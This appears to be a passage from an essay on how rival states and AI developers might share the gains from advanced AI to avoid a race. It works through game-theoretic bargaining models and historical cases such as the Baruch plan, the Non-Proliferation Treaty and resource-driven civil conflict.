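Now suppose that two governments jointly own an AI project that only one of them can run. Ideally, the government that values running it more would take over and compensate the other. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, show that all four demands can be met together if ownership starts out equal enough. For two owners whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the condition is

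r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3

where r₁ and r₂ are their shares. It holds if each owns between about 21% and 79%. If one of them owns everything, the problem is the one that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, and no efficient scheme exists.

A sole owner can only be a seller, so it always has a reason to exaggerate how much it values what it owns. A half owner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. Exaggerating would get it a better price if it sells but a worse one if it buys, so it has less to gain from exaggerating.

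Cramton and colleagues also design a bidding game that achieves the efficient result whenever one is possible. With two equal owners, the higher bidder takes the project and pays the other the difference between their bids. In the example, each owner's best bid is half the square of the project's value to it. If the project is worth 0.8 to one government and 0.4 to the other, they bid 0.32 and 0.08, and the winner pays 0.24. The winner ends up with 0.56, more than the 0.4 its original half was worth to it, and the loser gets 0.24 for a half it valued at 0.2.

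This is another reason to settle shares before a race. The American telecommunications regulator once planned to give out mobile telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues point out that the applicants would have done better to form a group, share the licence equally and then bid for it among themselves. A lottery winner could resell the licence but, as its sole owner, would face the difficulty that makes efficient sales impossible. The winner of an AI race would face the same difficulty.

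The 79% limit depends on the number of owners and the spread of their values. With the same spread, the largest owner can have up to 82% when there are 20 owners and 88% when there are 200. For some other spreads, almost any division works as long as nobody owns everything. Cramton and colleagues assume that all the owners draw their values from the same distribution, but a leader may have systematically more to gain from control than a laggard. They also assume that everyone has enough cash to buy out the others, but a poor country might value a project highly and still be unable to bid for it.

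A government might also refuse to accept the result. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.79, the winner pays less than 0.01, and the loser gives up a half share that it values at almost 0.4. Joining was still sensible because each owner gains on average, but this loser would want to withdraw once it saw the bids. A powerful state would be harder to hold to the agreement than a business partner, whom a court could compel to comply.

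### Hidden strength

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay ask when some form of negotiation could always prevent war between two states in a dispute. In their model, either state can reject a settlement at any stage, including the last. Whether such a negotiation exists depends on what information the states are hiding from each other.

If two states are hiding only how much a war would hurt them, a peaceful scheme always exists. Suppose both know that state A would win 60% of the time, but neither knows how much the other would suffer. A 60-40 split is better for each than fighting, because war would bring each the same share on average, minus the harm it suffered. This is true however small the harm is, so neither state has to reveal anything for the scheme to work.

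Fey and Ramsay prove that if a state's costs of war could be as low as zero, any scheme that always keeps the peace must give the state the same average share however willing it is to fight. Otherwise, every state would claim to be whichever kind gets more. A rule that gives more to states that are more willing to fight must include some risk of war to discourage false claims. For AI, this favours dividing the gains according to things everyone can observe, such as each side's stock of advanced chips, rather than in response to threats.

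Peace is harder to guarantee when parties hide their strength. Suppose two parties are dividing a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong party beats a weak one 85% of the time, equally strong parties each win half the time, and fighting costs each side 15. A strong party can therefore expect to gain 70 from fighting a weak one and 35 from fighting another strong one, or 52.5 on average.

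A scheme that always keeps the peace must give a strong party at least 52.5. It must give a weak party the same, because a weak party could otherwise claim to be strong without any risk. The two parties therefore need at least 105 in total, but only 100 is available. No negotiation can rule out conflict in this case, even though both parties know it would destroy 30.

In general, a scheme that always keeps the peace exists only if

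c₁ + c₂ ≥ W₁ + W₂ − 1

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of conflict as fractions of the prize, and W₁ and W₂ are the chances of victory that each party would expect if it were as strong as it could be. In the example, the combined cost is 0.30 and the right-hand side is 0.675 + 0.675 − 1 = 0.35. Fey and Ramsay note that an outsider could make up the difference, which is 5 here. If the conflict cost each side only 5, the outsider would have to add 25.

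Rival AI developers can hide much of their strength, which makes a deal harder to reach. Satellites can photograph data centres, but better training methods and the abilities of unreleased models are much easier to conceal. Inspections that revealed each developer's strength would remove this obstacle. But as an earlier section explained, they could also make a race more dangerous by revealing that it was close.

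### A mediator who can keep a secret

A mediator could learn each side's strength without revealing it to the other. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator with no money, no information of her own and no power to enforce anything can keep the peace as often as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

The example above fits their model. If the parties tell each other the truth, a strong party that knows its opponent is weak will insist on 70, because it could get that by fighting. An honest weak party gets 50 from a weak opponent and 30 from a strong one, or 40 on average. If it pretends to be strong, it gets 70 from a weak opponent. To discourage this lie, two parties that both claim to be strong must fight at least 80% of the time. Both really are strong in a quarter of cases, so the overall chance of a fight is at least 20%.

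The mediator can reduce this by listening to each side in private and revealing less:

| What the parties tell her | What she does |
|---|---|
| Both are weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One is strong, one is weak | Recommends 70 for the strong party in 62.5% of cases, and 50 each in the rest |
| Both are strong | Recommends 50 each in half the cases, and quits in the other half |

A strong party that hears "50 each" can't tell whether its opponent is weak. Given how often the mediator recommends this split, there is a 43% chance that the opponent is weak, so fighting would also get the strong party exactly 50 on average, and it has no reason to refuse. A strong party now gets only 62.5 on average against a weak one, so a weak party is less tempted to pretend to be strong. The mediator therefore doesn't have to quit as often to keep the parties honest, and the chance of conflict falls to 12.5%.

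Hörner and colleagues stress that the mediator must commit to quitting in some cases, even when another attempt might have prevented a war. If the parties expected her to keep trying, weak ones would have less to fear from lying. She must also keep what she learns confidential. An international AI inspectorate could play a similar role by examining both sides' systems and announcing only a recommended division. It couldn't do this if its rules required it to publish its findings.

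An experiment suggests that mediation's advantage may not hold in practice. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had people divide a resource under rules close to these. Some pairs sent messages to each other, while others sent them to a computer that followed the best mediation plan, which the participants knew. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer, as the theory predicts, but they did not settle peacefully more often.

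The plan leaves very little room for error. In the example, a strong party offered 50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak parties pretend to be strong, a strong party offered 50 is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, so fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues also found that many of the participants' mistakes barely reduced their own payoffs but made conflict much more likely. An AI agreement that depended on such a fine balance would be fragile, especially if the parties disagreed about how likely each was to be strong.

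### When any two can rob the third

With three parties, a division can fail even if nobody has any secrets. Suppose any two of them could together take the whole prize of 100. If all three divide it equally, two of them could take the third's share and have 50 each. The excluded party could then offer one of these two 60 and keep 40 for itself. Two of them could overturn that division too, and every one after it.

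In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can overturn. Here the core is empty, because a division is safe only if every pair receives at least 100 between them. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each party's share twice, so the prize would have to be at least 150.

A three-way agreement can become stable again if fighting would destroy enough of the prize. Under an equal division of the 100, any two parties together receive nearly 67. If they could secure only 66 by joining forces, because fighting destroyed the rest, they would gain nothing by breaking the agreement. The same is true whenever a pair could secure no more than two thirds of the prize. Measures that make AI systems hard to steal or quick to disable could therefore protect the agreement even if they could never stop a determined pair from winning.

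A stable division may also be very unequal. Suppose a pair can take everything only if it includes the leader. In a stable division, the leader and the first laggard must then together receive all 100, which leaves nothing for the second laggard. The same reasoning leaves nothing for the first, so the leader gets everything. The laggards would underbid each other to become the leader's partner until neither received anything. They could avoid this by bargaining as one, if each trusted the other not to make a separate deal.

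These examples treat strength as fixed, but a share of the gains from AI could buy more of it. *Pillage and Property* (Jordan, 2006) studies games in which stronger groups can rob weaker ones without losing anything, and strength can depend on wealth. Suppose strength equals wealth, and three parties hold 50, 25 and 25. The richest could rob either of the others, but the one it spared would then face a rival with 75. If the spared party can foresee this, it will help the victim, and together they are as strong as the attacker, so it cannot rob them. An equal division gives no such protection, because any two could rob the third and then hold 50 each, with neither able to rob the other.

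This kind of peace depends on parties having the foresight to help others. It would also end as soon as the richest party grew a little faster than the other two.

### Treaties that members can leave

Most proposed AI agreements would also ask the parties to restrain themselves, and a country can benefit from others' restraint without joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that a treaty that countries are free to leave can have many members mainly when they would gain little by cooperating.

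A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten countries can each restrain their AI development. Each country that does so loses 2.5 but lowers the danger for everyone, which is worth 1 to every country, including itself. No country will restrain itself alone, but three countries would each gain 0.5 if they did so together. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves too. But a fourth country will not join, because it gets 3 by staying out and would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining.

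| Cost of restraint to each country | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

When countries must give up a lot to show restraint, a treaty is worth having only if nearly all of them join. Each member then knows that its departure would end the treaty, but the countries have little to gain from it. If restraint requires them to give up little, a few countries are enough to keep the treaty going, and the others leave the work to them. An assurance contract, like the one suggested for the windfall clause, would solve the problem of joining, but it would not stop a country from leaving later unless someone could enforce it.

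Side payments can enlarge the treaty if its founders are bound to stay. In the first row of the table, the three founders would gain 1 each, or 3 in total, from a fourth member, while joining would leave the newcomer 1.5 worse off. The founders could pay it 1.6 and still come out ahead. But without that commitment, each founder would then do better to leave, getting 3 as an outsider instead of about 1 as a member, because the remaining three would still do better by continuing the treaty.

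A benefit that only members receive works better. Suppose each member also gets access to advanced AI systems worth 1.6, which it loses if it leaves. Even with all ten countries in the treaty, a member gets 10 − 2.5 + 1.6 = 9.1, while a country that leaves gets 9. Sharing the gains would then keep all ten countries in a treaty that would otherwise shrink to three members. This works only if the leader keeps supplying access, and only for benefits the leader can withdraw, which excludes model weights because a country that had received them would keep them after leaving.

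### Repeated dealings

Parties that expect to meet again can enforce an agreement themselves, by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheats. Suppose two labs get 3 each in every round in which both hold back, and 1 each when both race. A lab that races alone gets 5 in that round, but from then on both race. With a discount factor of δ per round, keeping the agreement is worth 3 / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). The agreement holds if

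δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Labs with a discount factor of 0.95 would easily keep the agreement in a contest that never ended. But an AI race may end when someone reaches a decisive lead. Suppose there is a 50% chance after each round that the race ends, and that what happens afterwards doesn't depend on who kept the agreement. A payoff in the next round is then worth only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 as much as one today. Keeping the agreement is worth about 5.7 and cheating about 5.9, so both labs cheat. If racing while the other held back also made a lab more likely to win, the temptation to cheat would be even stronger.

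Faster detection can save the agreement, because a round is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. If the round in this example lasts a year, monthly checks would raise the effective discount factor to 0.94 a month. Cheating would be worthwhile only if it went unnoticed for about 11 months or more. If AI progress became so fast that the race had a 50% chance of ending each month, inspectors would have to detect cheating in less than a month.

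Even when labs give future payoffs a lot of weight, restraint is possible but not certain. If each lab expects the other to race forever, both do best to race. The threat of punishment may also not be credible, because after one lab cheats, both would gain more by forgiving and starting again, and a lab that expects forgiveness has less reason to hold back.

### A cooperative equilibrium for AI developers?

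*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) claims to prove that developers of artificial general intelligence can sustain cooperation under certain conditions. It describes a hypothetical consortium whose members register their large training runs in advance and share model weights. A verified violation would trigger automatic sanctions within 72 hours, including loss of access to the shared weights. In the model, each developer decides in every round whether to cooperate or defect, how much computing power to use and whether to share its information.

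The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't match the model. The equation for a developer's payoff doesn't include the choice between cooperating and defecting, so it can't be used to calculate what a defector would gain. Sharing information also has no downside in the model. It speeds up the developer's own progress and adds to a pool of knowledge that the developer benefits from, without making any rival more capable. A developer would therefore share everything even if nobody could punish it for keeping secrets. The model leaves out the main reason real companies keep secrets, which is that sharing would help their rivals.

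Young's treatment of punishment also needs a sign change. It requires a defector to suffer a large security loss, but the proof enters this loss as a positive payoff. Read literally, the condition makes being punished more attractive than defecting.

Monitoring is a further problem, because the proof assumes that everyone sees every violation, whereas the model assumes that an audit detects a violation only 80% of the time. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, if each round brings a probability q of detecting a cheat, and there are no false alarms, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to

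1 / (1 + q)

When q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.56, which patient developers could easily meet. But in Young's model, inspectors audit only randomly chosen developers. If they audited half the developers in each round, q would fall to 0.4 and the threshold would rise to 0.71.

Young's game also continues forever, so it leaves out the hardest problem in an AI race, which is that one side may win. A developer expelled from the consortium would keep the weights it had already received, so the threat of expulsion would be weakest just when the shared models had become good enough for a developer to finish the race alone. Young calls the framework a first sketch and acknowledges that a lab might hide a small training run and scale it up later.

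Fudenberg and Koh's model, described at the start, gives stronger reason to think that AI firms could restrain each other when the danger is high. Unlike Young's, it derives the firms' payoffs from how fast each chooses to go and allows for a disaster that ends the contest.

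## What earlier bargains over wealth and weapons show

Governments and armed groups have often tried to end a dangerous contest by sharing something valuable. Some bargains concerned weapons that might have given one side a decisive lead, and others concerned public office, territory or income from oil and minerals. None closely resembles a bargain over AI, but they can test some of the models' assumptions, such as that a laggard will believe an offer or that a richer country will be calmer.

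### The offer to share atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put the technology under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the proposal developed and why it failed.

The most detailed version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, came in March 1946 from consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought that inspections alone could not stop a country from cheating, so they proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and do all the work that had military uses. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. Its plants would be spread across several countries, so that none would have a dangerous advantage if the arrangement collapsed. A plan for two rivals to divide their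 AI chips between their territories follows the same logic.

The financier Bernard Baruch made the official American proposal tougher before presenting it in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with a very different plan.

| Plan | What countries would share or give up | Order of the steps | Protection against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | All dangerous work goes to the UN authority | Information first, then plants, with American bombs last | UN ownership, and plants spread among countries |
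| Baruch | The same, except that private companies keep mining and refining | A survey of Soviet resources first | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto |
| Gromyko | All countries give up atomic weapons and exchange information | Destruction of all bombs within three months | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Much of the trouble lay in the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, how far its scientists had got and how much uranium and thorium it had. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have revealed both at the start, and Washington could then have decided whether to continue, having given up very little. Gromyko's plan put the greatest early risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs almost at once.

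Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, the power of each permanent member of the UN Security Council to block its decisions. His critics replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

The Soviet Union also had reasons to refuse a better-ordered plan. Inspectors could find its secret sites and help an enemy bomb them, and foreign visitors might weaken the regime's control. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the United States to control any international authority in practice, since it and its allies dominated the UN. Stalin had in any case committed himself to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

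American support was not very deep either. Many officials wanted the bomb to make up for a shrinking army in Europe, and thought their monopoly would last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

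In terms of the seizure condition, the Soviet Union thought it had a good chance of catching up and little chance of receiving what the Americans promised. The promised share was also small next to the military value of a bomb, because nobody yet knew what atomic energy was worth commercially. The plan's failure is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to exchange control safely than about whether a large share could have secured restraint.

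Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any one of several obstacles could have defeated the plan, and that more skilful diplomacy would probably not have saved it. For example, any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They suggest that a bargain might have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, but in Stafford and Trager's model of trading technology for restraint, a laggard close behind the leader may prefer to race.

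### The war that did not happen

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States held a great advantage that it could expect to lose, which is the position Powell's model treats as most dangerous. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was friendly to pacifism, called for threatening it with war.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Washington did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war. Even a limited strike would probably have started a general war, in which Soviet forces could have occupied Europe for a year or more. Many officials also saw no great hurry because they underestimated the Soviet programme, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956.

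That last reason weakens the hope that openness will calm an AI race. Zaidi and Dafoe think that reliable news of Soviet progress could have triggered a war. Not knowing about that progress may have helped the United States stay at peace, although it also left the country unprepared for the Soviet test.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. Once a country can be sure of retaliating, more bombs add little to its security, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. Private companies build most AI, and it already has great commercial value. Inspectors can also find a nuclear test or a uranium plant more easily than a new training method. Zaidi and Dafoe see some advantages today, because the great powers know more about each other than in 1946 and their interests are less completely opposed.

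### Reactors in exchange for giving up bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, looks like a more successful trade. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian plants. In return, Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament.

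Historians disagree about whether countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for nuclear technology. Swango (2014) doubts that they did in *The United States and the Role of Nuclear Co-operation and Assistance in the Design of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. If Swango is right, most members renounced nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as an alliance with a nuclear power, and the treaty is weak evidence that sharing technology can persuade countries to show restraint. But Gibbons (2020) argues in *Supply to Deny* that American nuclear assistance helped bring countries into the treaty.

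Even if the offer attracted members, it could have helped some of them build bombs. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. This holds even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that any form of nuclear assistance can be misused.

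Other researchers have found similar links for other kinds of help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites Kroenig on sensitive assistance, which includes help with making the material for bombs, and Brown and Kaplow on technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brown and Kaplow found the link for aid with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel.

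A civilian nuclear programme could lead to a bomb in three ways. It gives a country trained people and a source of plutonium, which power reactors produce as they run. It creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may later want a weapons project for its own prestige or budget. And it provides an excuse for buying equipment that can also make bomb material, as Iran did under the cover of Article 4 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

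Yet Miller finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely than others to seek weapons or, when they did seek them, to succeed. He suggests that a civilian programme makes a country more technically able to build a bomb but makes building one politically harder. Foreign suppliers, visible reactors and regular inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch. Sanctions also do more harm to a country that depends on foreign help to keep its reactors running.

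These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts agreements to cooperate, many of which never lead to a power station, while Miller counts countries that are producing nuclear electricity or building reactors for it. Both also face the problem that countries do not receive reactors at random. A government that already wants a bomb may look for civilian help, making the help seem more dangerous than it is, but suppliers may also prefer countries they trust, making it seem safer. Because few countries have ever sought the bomb, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a modest one.

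An offer of technology could also make each recipient more dangerous and still reduce the total danger. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries would join a treaty without the offer, and that each member has a 2% chance of starting a weapons programme while each outsider has a 15% chance. On average, 7.2 programmes would start. Now suppose the offer doubles the members' chance to 4%. If it also raises membership to 90, the average falls to 5.1, but if it raises membership only to 70, the average rises slightly to 7.3. These numbers are invented, and they assume that joining restrains a country. If the extra members never wanted a bomb, the offer would only add to the danger.

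Miller attributes the weak link between reactors and bombs largely to governments that feared reactors would lead to bombs and acted to prevent it. His result therefore doesn't justify sharing dual-use AI without safeguards. Nuclear safeguards may also be hard to copy for AI. A country with a power reactor still has to separate plutonium or enrich uranium before it can make a bomb, and inspectors can look for the plants that do this. But a general AI model might help with both medicine and cyberattacks on the same chips.

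### Helping a rival to avoid accidents

Safety technology seems easier to share, because an accident in one country can harm its rival too. In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, without sharing detailed designs. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States worked closely with Russia to secure nuclear weapons, but in the 1990s it declined to help China with such locks.

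Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, attributes the differences partly to how complicated the technology was. An official can describe a simple lock in a conversation or a speech, but sharing a more advanced system may require engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, which could reveal how the weapons themselves work. Such help requires trust between the experts, which takes years to build. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of political relations at the time.

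Those relations can stop cooperation that both sides once wanted. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. The United States led in all these fields, and China was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear dangers, says that competition between them has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

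The United States didn't need a Soviet promise in return for sharing the idea of locks on nuclear weapons, because it would benefit directly if an unauthorised Soviet launch became less likely. A gift with no conditions needs no enforcement, but it also gives the receiver no new reason to stop racing. Sharing AI safety methods would be riskier, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful as a weapon, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

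### When more wealth brings more fighting

Research on oil, coffee and minerals suggests that the effect of new wealth on people's willingness to fight depends on where the wealth goes. Proposals to share the gains from AI are often based on the assumption that making people richer will make them less willing to fight.

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) distinguishes an opportunity cost effect, in which higher wages give people more to lose by joining an armed group, from a rapacity effect, in which more wealth that an armed group can capture gives it more to fight for. In the seizure condition, the opportunity cost effect raises the value of holding back, and the rapacity effect raises the value of the prize.

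Dube and Vargas test this in Colombia during its civil war. World markets set the prices of coffee and oil, so fighting in a particular town is unlikely to have caused a price change. This let them test whether violence changed more in the municipalities that depended most on each product. Coffee employs many people, and when its price fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in places that grew more of it. When the price of oil rose, local governments in the oil region took in more money, and violence rose there too. They found the same pattern in six other farming and natural resource sectors.

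So a fall in one price and a rise in another both led to more violence. An example shows why. Suppose a farm worker can earn 10 in a season, or join an armed group with a one in four chance of getting 50. Joining is worth 12.5 on average, so the worker joins. If the wage rises to 15, the worker stays on the farm. But if the loot also rises to 80, joining is worth 20 and the worker joins.

With a wage of 10 and loot of 50, a public dividend of 5 would keep this worker at home only if fighters lost it. Similarly, shares in an AI company better deter a rival state from racing if the state forfeits them by doing so. An armed group might also try to seize the fund that pays the dividend, since a single treasury is easier to steal than wages spread across thousands of households. The same concern applies to any body that would hold the proceeds of a windfall clause or a national wealth fund.

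Evidence from African mines also points to the danger of a larger prize. In *This mine is mine!*, Berman, Rohner and colleagues (2017) divided the continent into squares half a degree on each side, about 55 kilometres at the equator. They compared mining for 14 minerals with records of violent events from 1997 to 2010, again using changes in world prices. Mining increased local conflict, and the long rise in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence across African countries in the period. They also show that a group's control of a mining area helps turn local fighting into wider violence, as one would expect if the mine pays for further fighting.

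The quarter is an upper estimate, reached by applying local estimates to whole countries. When fighting moves from one district to another, violence near a mine can rise by more than the national total does. Studies of whole countries have also found different results. *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, by Bazzi and Blattman, finds that export prices have no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, and finds weak evidence that higher prices make existing wars shorter and less deadly. A larger prize may therefore affect where armed groups fight more than whether a country goes to war.

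Rules can reduce the danger. Claire Lapique, writing for the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, reports that Berman and colleagues found positive effects from anti-corruption and transparency measures. These might make a mine's income harder to capture, even if the mine is worth just as much.

An AI company is much harder for an armed band to run than a mine, because it needs specialists, electricity and a supply of chips. But higher wages in the rest of the economy would do little to stop the people who already have access to the company's systems.

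### Sharing power after civil wars

Peace settlements often divide power as well as money. Former enemies may share government posts, give a region self-rule, merge their armies or divide public revenue. These terms are meant to protect each side from the other, so they are closer to power-sharing than to ordinary benefit-sharing.

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement shared more kinds of power (political, territorial, military and economic). This fits the idea that several weak protections can together reassure a party that would not trust any one of them.

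A signed promise may matter less than what the parties then do. Jarstad and Nilsson (2008), in *From Words to Deeds*, studied whether the parties to 83 peace agreements carried out their terms. They found that peace was more likely to last where the parties had carried out the military and territorial terms, but found no such link for sharing political office. One reason may be that military and territorial concessions require a greater sacrifice, so they are better evidence of the giver's intentions. They can also be harder to reverse. A president can dismiss a minister in a day, but it is harder to take back a province from a group that governs it and has armed supporters there.

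These links could mislead, because the parties to a conflict that is easy to settle may also find it easier to agree to share power. Suppose half of all conflicts are easy, with an 80% chance of lasting peace, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Suppose sharing power changes neither figure, but three quarters of the easy conflicts and one quarter of the hard ones end with a power-sharing deal. Peace will then last in 70% of the cases with a deal and 50% of those without one, a gap of 20 percentage points that the deals did not cause.

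The error can also make helpful deals look useless. If mediators insist on detailed power-sharing mainly in the hardest conflicts, the same numbers give 50% with a deal and 70% without, even if the deals do a great deal of good. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing wars of similar length and cost, but they cannot measure everything the parties knew about each other when they signed. With only 38 wars, a few unusual cases could also change the result.

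Civil wars differ from an AI race in what the parties know and in how long their power lasts. After years of fighting, each side in a civil war usually knows roughly how strong the other is, which removes one of Fearon's two obstacles to a deal. Foreign peacekeepers can also protect both sides while they disarm, but no outside force could protect a laggard from a leader with a decisive lead. A former rebel army that keeps its own units and home region may still be able to fight ten years later, whereas a laggard's share of AI capability could lose its value much sooner as the leader advanced.

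## Practical problems of dividing the gains

Peace settlements usually divide things that people can count, such as government posts, provinces and oil revenue. The gains from AI are harder to count, and some of them are useless to a country without engineers or reliable electricity. Even if the leader in AI keeps its word, the recipients may therefore get much less than they expected.

### Motives, routes and what recipients need

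GovAI finds three motives behind calls to share AI internationally. Some supporters want faster growth in poorer countries and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Others want those countries to be able to build, choose and regulate AI for themselves, which GovAI calls technological self-determination. The third motive is self-interest, since a leading state might share AI to win allies, to bring other countries under common safety rules, or to give them less reason to race.

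The motives for sharing AI can conflict. Cheap access to an American model might raise incomes in Kenya and win customers for an American company without helping Kenya build its own systems.

Each of the three forms of sharing described at the start (resources, access and money) works only if the recipient already has certain things:

| What the leader shares | Examples | What the recipient needs first |
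|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, training for engineers, knowledge of training methods | The other resources on this list, and reliable power |
| Access to AI systems | Apps, online connections for software developers, models to download | Internet access, suitable devices and systems that work in local languages |
| Money | Company profits, tax revenue, dividends | A trustworthy way to pay people, and useful things to buy |

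About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% were online in 2023, and GovAI cites a study that found 47% of the region's city dwellers online but only 12% of its rural population. Giving a country chips would also achieve little without people who know how to use them, and those people often move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

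Price and language are further barriers. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Even a free voice assistant would be of little use to a farmer who speaks only Yoruba, a West African language. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026).

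Markets may spread some of the benefits without any agreement. GovAI noted in early 2025 that prices were falling quickly and that most of the world could download models close to the best available. This makes it harder to use access as a reward for restraint. If a laggard could get a system worth 15 to it on the open market whether or not it raced, an offer of access worth 20 would add an incentive of only 5 to hold back.

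### Gains that are hard to measure

A promise to share a tenth of the gains means little until the parties agree on how to measure them. Suppose an AI company has sales of 200 and costs of 100, and owes 10% of its profit, or 10, to an international fund. If it first pays 80 to its own subsidiary in another country for the right to use its model, its profit at home falls to 20 and it pays the fund only 2. Under a windfall clause, the subsidiary's profit would count too, but a single country's tax office may be unable to include it.

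Much of the value from AI also never becomes profit. Suppose an online service costs 3 to provide and a company with no competitors sells it for 10, making a profit of 7. If competitors force the price down to 4, the profit falls to 1 and users gain 6. The total gain is the same, but a fund that takes a tenth of profits now gets 0.1 instead of 0.7, and people without internet access get none of the 6.

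*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that gains have to be visible, lasting and open to a public claim before they can pay for broad transfers. Competition may make AI markets fairer, but it can leave less profit to share. The paper finds that raising the public's share of AI profits from a low level to about a third can do as much good as a large advance in AI, and that going on to full nationalisation adds less.

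One remedy is to tax sales, which are harder to hide than profit. A 5% tax on sales would collect 10 from the company in the first example, wherever it reported its profit. But a competitor with sales of 200 and costs of 195 would also owe 10, twice its profit. A fund could instead own shares in AI companies, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do through public investment, but the fund might wait years for dividends from a company that spent everything on data centres.

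### Dangerous uses

An AI system that helps one laboratory design a vaccine might help another make a virus more dangerous. GovAI warns that sharing powerful systems, or the chips to build them, could help governments spy on their citizens and help terrorists develop weapons. Some of this harm would cross borders, and poorer countries would have the least money to deal with it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back after discovering a danger.

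Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a model on their own computers and letting others use it over the internet. They can then refuse dangerous requests and block people who break the rules. Cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers are running, to catch anyone secretly training a dangerous model. GovAI also suggests controls inside the chips, though these need much more research.

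A leader in AI could start by sharing narrow tools that are harder to turn into weapons, such as software that helps farmers or improves public health services. Some information is worth sharing even with a rival. The United States shares data on the positions of satellites with other governments, including China's, because a collision could harm everyone's satellites.

Sharing resources can also bring more competitors to the front of the race, and in Gan's model, adding a fourth lab makes each lab less willing to delay. GovAI concludes that for some kinds of sharing, the added danger could outweigh all the benefits.

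### Access that the giver can withdraw

Keeping a model on the developer's computers makes it safer but leaves its users dependent on the developer. Suppose a country's health service is worth 6 a year with its old methods and 10 with a foreign AI system. After five years, the staff who knew the old methods have left, and without the system the service would be worth only 2. By threatening to cut off access, the supplier could now demand concessions worth up to 8 a year, twice the 4 that the system originally added.

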